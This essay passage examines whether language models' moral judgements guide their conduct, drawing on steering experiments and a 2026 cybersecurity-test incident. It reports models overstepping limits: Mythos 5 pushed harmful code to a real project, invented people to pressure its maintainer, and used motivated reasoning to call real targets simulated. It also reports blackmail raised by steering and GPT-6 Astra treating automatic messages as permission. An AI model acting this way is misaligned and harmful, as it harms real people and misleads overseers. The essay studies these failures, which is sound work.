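In 68 of the 70 combinations of 14 models and five foundations, the model's score for the foundation rose and fell roughly in proportion to the push. The researchers also used a method that breaks activations down into many narrower features, only a few of which are active at once. In one model, care divided into features for physical suffering and features for emotional distress. In the four models where they tried it, pushing along the ten features closest to a foundation usually moved the answers at least as much as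 pushing along the foundation's own direction.

This is good evidence for the second claim, better than a model's answers alone could provide. But researchers cannot always steer a model with a direction they can read. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) reports an experiment on Gemma 4 12B with questionnaire items about competitive and helpful motives. The direction found by a probe, a simple program for reading information from activations, did not work for steering. A direction calculated by subtracting averages did change the model's ratings of the competitive items, but stronger steering also changed its ratings of the other items.

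Yu and colleagues contrast an internal moral structure with superficial "moral mimicry". Their results count against the idea that a model only matches surface phrases, but they don't solve the facsimile problem, because a good imitator also needs to distinguish care from convention to predict what people will write about each. Steering along the moral directions also shifted the models' answers about political ideology, much as one would expect from research on people. That could mean that the models have an organised set of values, or only that they have learned which opinions tend to occur together in human writing. In either case, the researchers measured questionnaire ratings, and agreeing strongly that compassion is a virtue doesn't guarantee compassionate conduct.

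### Emotion concepts and blackmail

Some of the strongest evidence for the third claim concerns emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. According to Anthropic's summary, they listed 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "brooding", and had the model write short stories in which characters felt each emotion. They then fed the stories back through the model and recorded the activation pattern characteristic of each emotion.

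The researchers then steered the model in a simulated company where it had an opportunity to blackmail someone. Goldenberg and Gross (2026) report in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that the model ordinarily resorted to blackmail in 22 per cent of runs. The rate rose to 72 per cent when the researchers strengthened the pattern for "desperate" and suppressed the one for "calm", and fell to zero when they steered the other way.

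So these patterns affect what the model does as well as what it says about itself. Sofroniew and colleagues call them "functional emotions" and do not claim that the model feels them. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross think even this term goes too far. They argue that the model has learned to represent emotion concepts rather than to have emotions. When a person is afraid, her attention narrows, her decisions speed up and her body prepares to act, and these changes last until the danger passes. Goldenberg and Gross say the patterns in Claude only alter what it writes next, as any other feature of the context would.

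Goldenberg and Gross are probably right that nobody has shown the wider changes. Part of their argument is that a model's processing has a fixed structure, but that doesn't settle whether the changes occur, because how much weight a model gives to different parts of a text varies with the text. Researchers could check whether the pattern for fear makes a model give more weight to threats, and whether it keeps doing so as a conversation continues. Goldenberg and Gross say such evidence would persuade them, whether or not the system had a body.

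*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) raises a different difficulty, that a model can represent fear while attributing it to a character or a user. A novelist who makes her hero more desperate will probably have him behave worse, without becoming desperate herself. Anthropic similarly compares the model to an actor whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance. Steering can therefore change how an agent treats people without showing whose emotion the steered pattern represents. Even if the emotion is a character's, the conduct can still do harm, since a model with access to email could send the character's threats to a real person.

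Desperation is also not a moral motive. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026) is more relevant because it tests how models represent an agent's moral history, meaning the good or bad acts in the story so far. In seven of eight models, steering this representation in both directions shifted moral choices as intended. On a separate set of stories, steering worked in both directions in only five or six of the eight, depending on the measure. A model may choose the kinder act because it represents itself as a kind agent, or because kind acts usually follow kind acts in stories.

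To show that a model has sympathetic concern, researchers would need to find a representation of another's distress that guides the model towards relieving it in many situations, including new ones. If suppressing that representation stopped the helping, they would have shown that the model responds to distress as an agent with a moral motive would. They still could not tell from this whether the distress troubled the model.

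### The July 2026 test

Steering experiments change a model's conduct from inside. An incident in July 2026 let researchers study an unsteered model's conduct and compare it with the model's moral judgements. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing how well models could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. It had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity.

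UK AISI ran the challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, a model took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, it submitted harmful code to an unrelated software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

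Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the task and affected real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs. Anthropic called the model's behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

In its notes, Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", so it might have believed they were part of the exercise. Someone who fires at a person he honestly mistakes for a dummy has made a factual error and is not necessarily indifferent to human life. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

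On long tasks, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and inserted up to 16 pieces of information, all suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue its task from each edited summary in a simulated environment, where it could harm nobody, and separately used each summary to ask it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

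With about four pieces of information added, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not that continuing would harm a real person and go beyond the task. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 added, so an honest mistake about whether the maintainer was real cannot fully explain what it did.

The researchers next added a section telling the model not to attack, and it then attacked in 3 of 25 runs. In these replays, Mythos 5 behaved like a child who knows that pushing hurts but usually stops only when the teacher forbids it. Because the researchers added the ban to the other information, the experiment does not show how well a ban alone would have worked.

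Järviniemi and colleagues gave the same test to six other models and found this gap in all but Claude Opus 5.5. The other five also frequently continued the attack in circumstances where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The size of the gap depended somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of the gap in just three models.

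### A judgement that did not guide action

The model may have judged the attack harmful while carrying it out and gone ahead regardless, or it may have been able to make that judgement but not stopped to make it. Asking a model whether an act would hurt someone prompts it to consider harm, but the task itself may not. In the replays, only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs that included an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm, depending on the model, so inattention probably explains many of these runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) also reports that attacks were less likely if a model recognised the harm early, but that models almost never stopped once they had begun.

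Inattention doesn't explain every case. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes tests of early versions of Mythos Preview, a related model. Researchers found that the model's internal representation of "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active, yet it performed the act anyway. The final version seems to have behaved better. The active representation doesn't show that the model felt guilty, since it may only mark the act as one that people feel guilty about. But if the model was representing the act as shameful at the time, it had not simply overlooked the moral issue.

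Either way, correct moral answers were a poor guide to conduct. The same can be true of people. Some young children, for example, know that stealing is wrong but expect a thief to feel good about it. A model's score on moral questions is therefore evidence about whether it has moral concepts, but much weaker evidence about whether those concepts will restrain it during a long and difficult task.

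Moral judgement may sometimes affect what models do. When Opus 5 declined to attack in a later evaluation, its main stated reason was that attacking was harmful or outside the task. That reason counts as evidence of this only if it influenced the decision.

### Whether the written reasoning can be trusted

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning is faithful if it reflects what produced the act. One way to test this is to remove the fact a stated reason depends on, as in the case of Heinz and the useless drug.

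The edited summaries amount to such a test. Mythos 5 had often justified the attack on the grounds that its target was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues supplied more and more evidence against this, and the attacks continued. If the attacks had depended on that justification, they should have stopped at least some of the time.

The arguments were also bad. The project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and Mythos 5 often inferred from it that the maintainer was an AI. But human programmers use such assistants too. The file was about as likely to be there if the maintainer was human, so it was very weak evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues asked models whether the maintainer was real and counted how often their answers used any of 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument. Mythos 5 used them most often. Every invalid argument the researchers found favoured the conclusion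 that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the task to continue.

The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". A lack of ability does not explain it well, because Mythos 5 is more capable than some of the models that made fewer such errors, and random errors should sometimes point the other way. They think the underlying bias is towards finishing the assigned task, but admit that their evidence for this is indirect. They also counted the arguments in the model's answers to questions. Their check of its private reasoning found a similar pattern but was only preliminary.

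In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) found more mixed behaviour in an OpenAI model. In the ten scenarios that had produced the most misconduct, GPT-6 Astra asked the user for permission to do something specific in 82 per cent of runs. It always received the same automatic message, telling it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44 per cent of runs it treated this message as permission, sometimes after noting that no human had written it. It also sometimes attacked a target it had already classed as off limits.

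When the researchers added a line saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, the number of runs with an attack fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. If the model's reasoning about the limits of its task had no effect on its conduct, a clearer limit should have made little difference. So what GPT-6 Astra wrote about those limits probably did reflect something that affected its conduct, even though its generous reading of them looks like a search for an excuse.

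Written reasoning can therefore mislead an observer in two ways. It may contain an excuse that did not produce the act, or a genuine limit that the model then ignores. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they relied heavily on evidence from the models under investigation and could not see how to verify it, but they add that they could not have understood the incident without it.

### Good conduct by a model that suspects a test

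To find out how common such attacks were, AISI built 100 simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them. The Opus and Mythos models are Anthropic's, and the others are OpenAI's. The table gives the share of runs in which each model attempted the final stage of an attack on an outsider, and the main reason it gave in runs where it did not go through with one:

| Model | Attempted the final stage | Main stated reason for not doing so |
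|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have perfect scores. But GPT-5.5's stated reason for holding back was mostly that it expected the attack to be difficult. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that such a model might misbehave more often when misbehaving is easier.

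The newer Anthropic models behaved much better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed. AISI is more cautious, because the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their restraint, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2 per cent of its runs. The comparison therefore cannot show how much better training or this suspicion contributed to the improvement.

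Suppose an observer gives even odds that a model refrains from a harmful action because of the harm, rather than because it suspects a test. A model motivated by the harm refrains with probability 0.99, whether or not it suspects a test. A model motivated by the test refrains with probability 0.95 when it suspects one and 0.4 when it does not. If the model suspects a test and refrains, the probability that harm is its reason rises only from 0.5 to 0.51. If it refrains without suspecting a test, the probability rises to 0.71. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how little an observer learns about a model's motives from its good behaviour when it suspects a test.

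A more favourable possibility is that suspecting a test works like the mirror in Batson's coin study, and prompts a model to consider whom it could hurt rather than fear being caught. The model would then hold back because of the harm, but it might not think of the harm in ordinary work.

Bad conduct can be harder to interpret when a model suspects that its surroundings aren't real. In 89 per cent of its runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated. A model that thinks nothing around it is real has less reason to worry about hurting anyone, so its 32 per cent figure may overstate what it would do to real people. But Mythos 5 stated that people were simulated when they were real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when a model says that its surroundings are simulated.

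Steering might help to separate these explanations. If researchers could find the activation pattern for suspecting a test, they could suppress it and see whether the model still refrained. They would first have to check that they had removed the suspicion and not just confused the model. Observing models in ordinary use would avoid an artificial scenario but would not remove the doubt altogether, because some models write that they are in a simulation even then.
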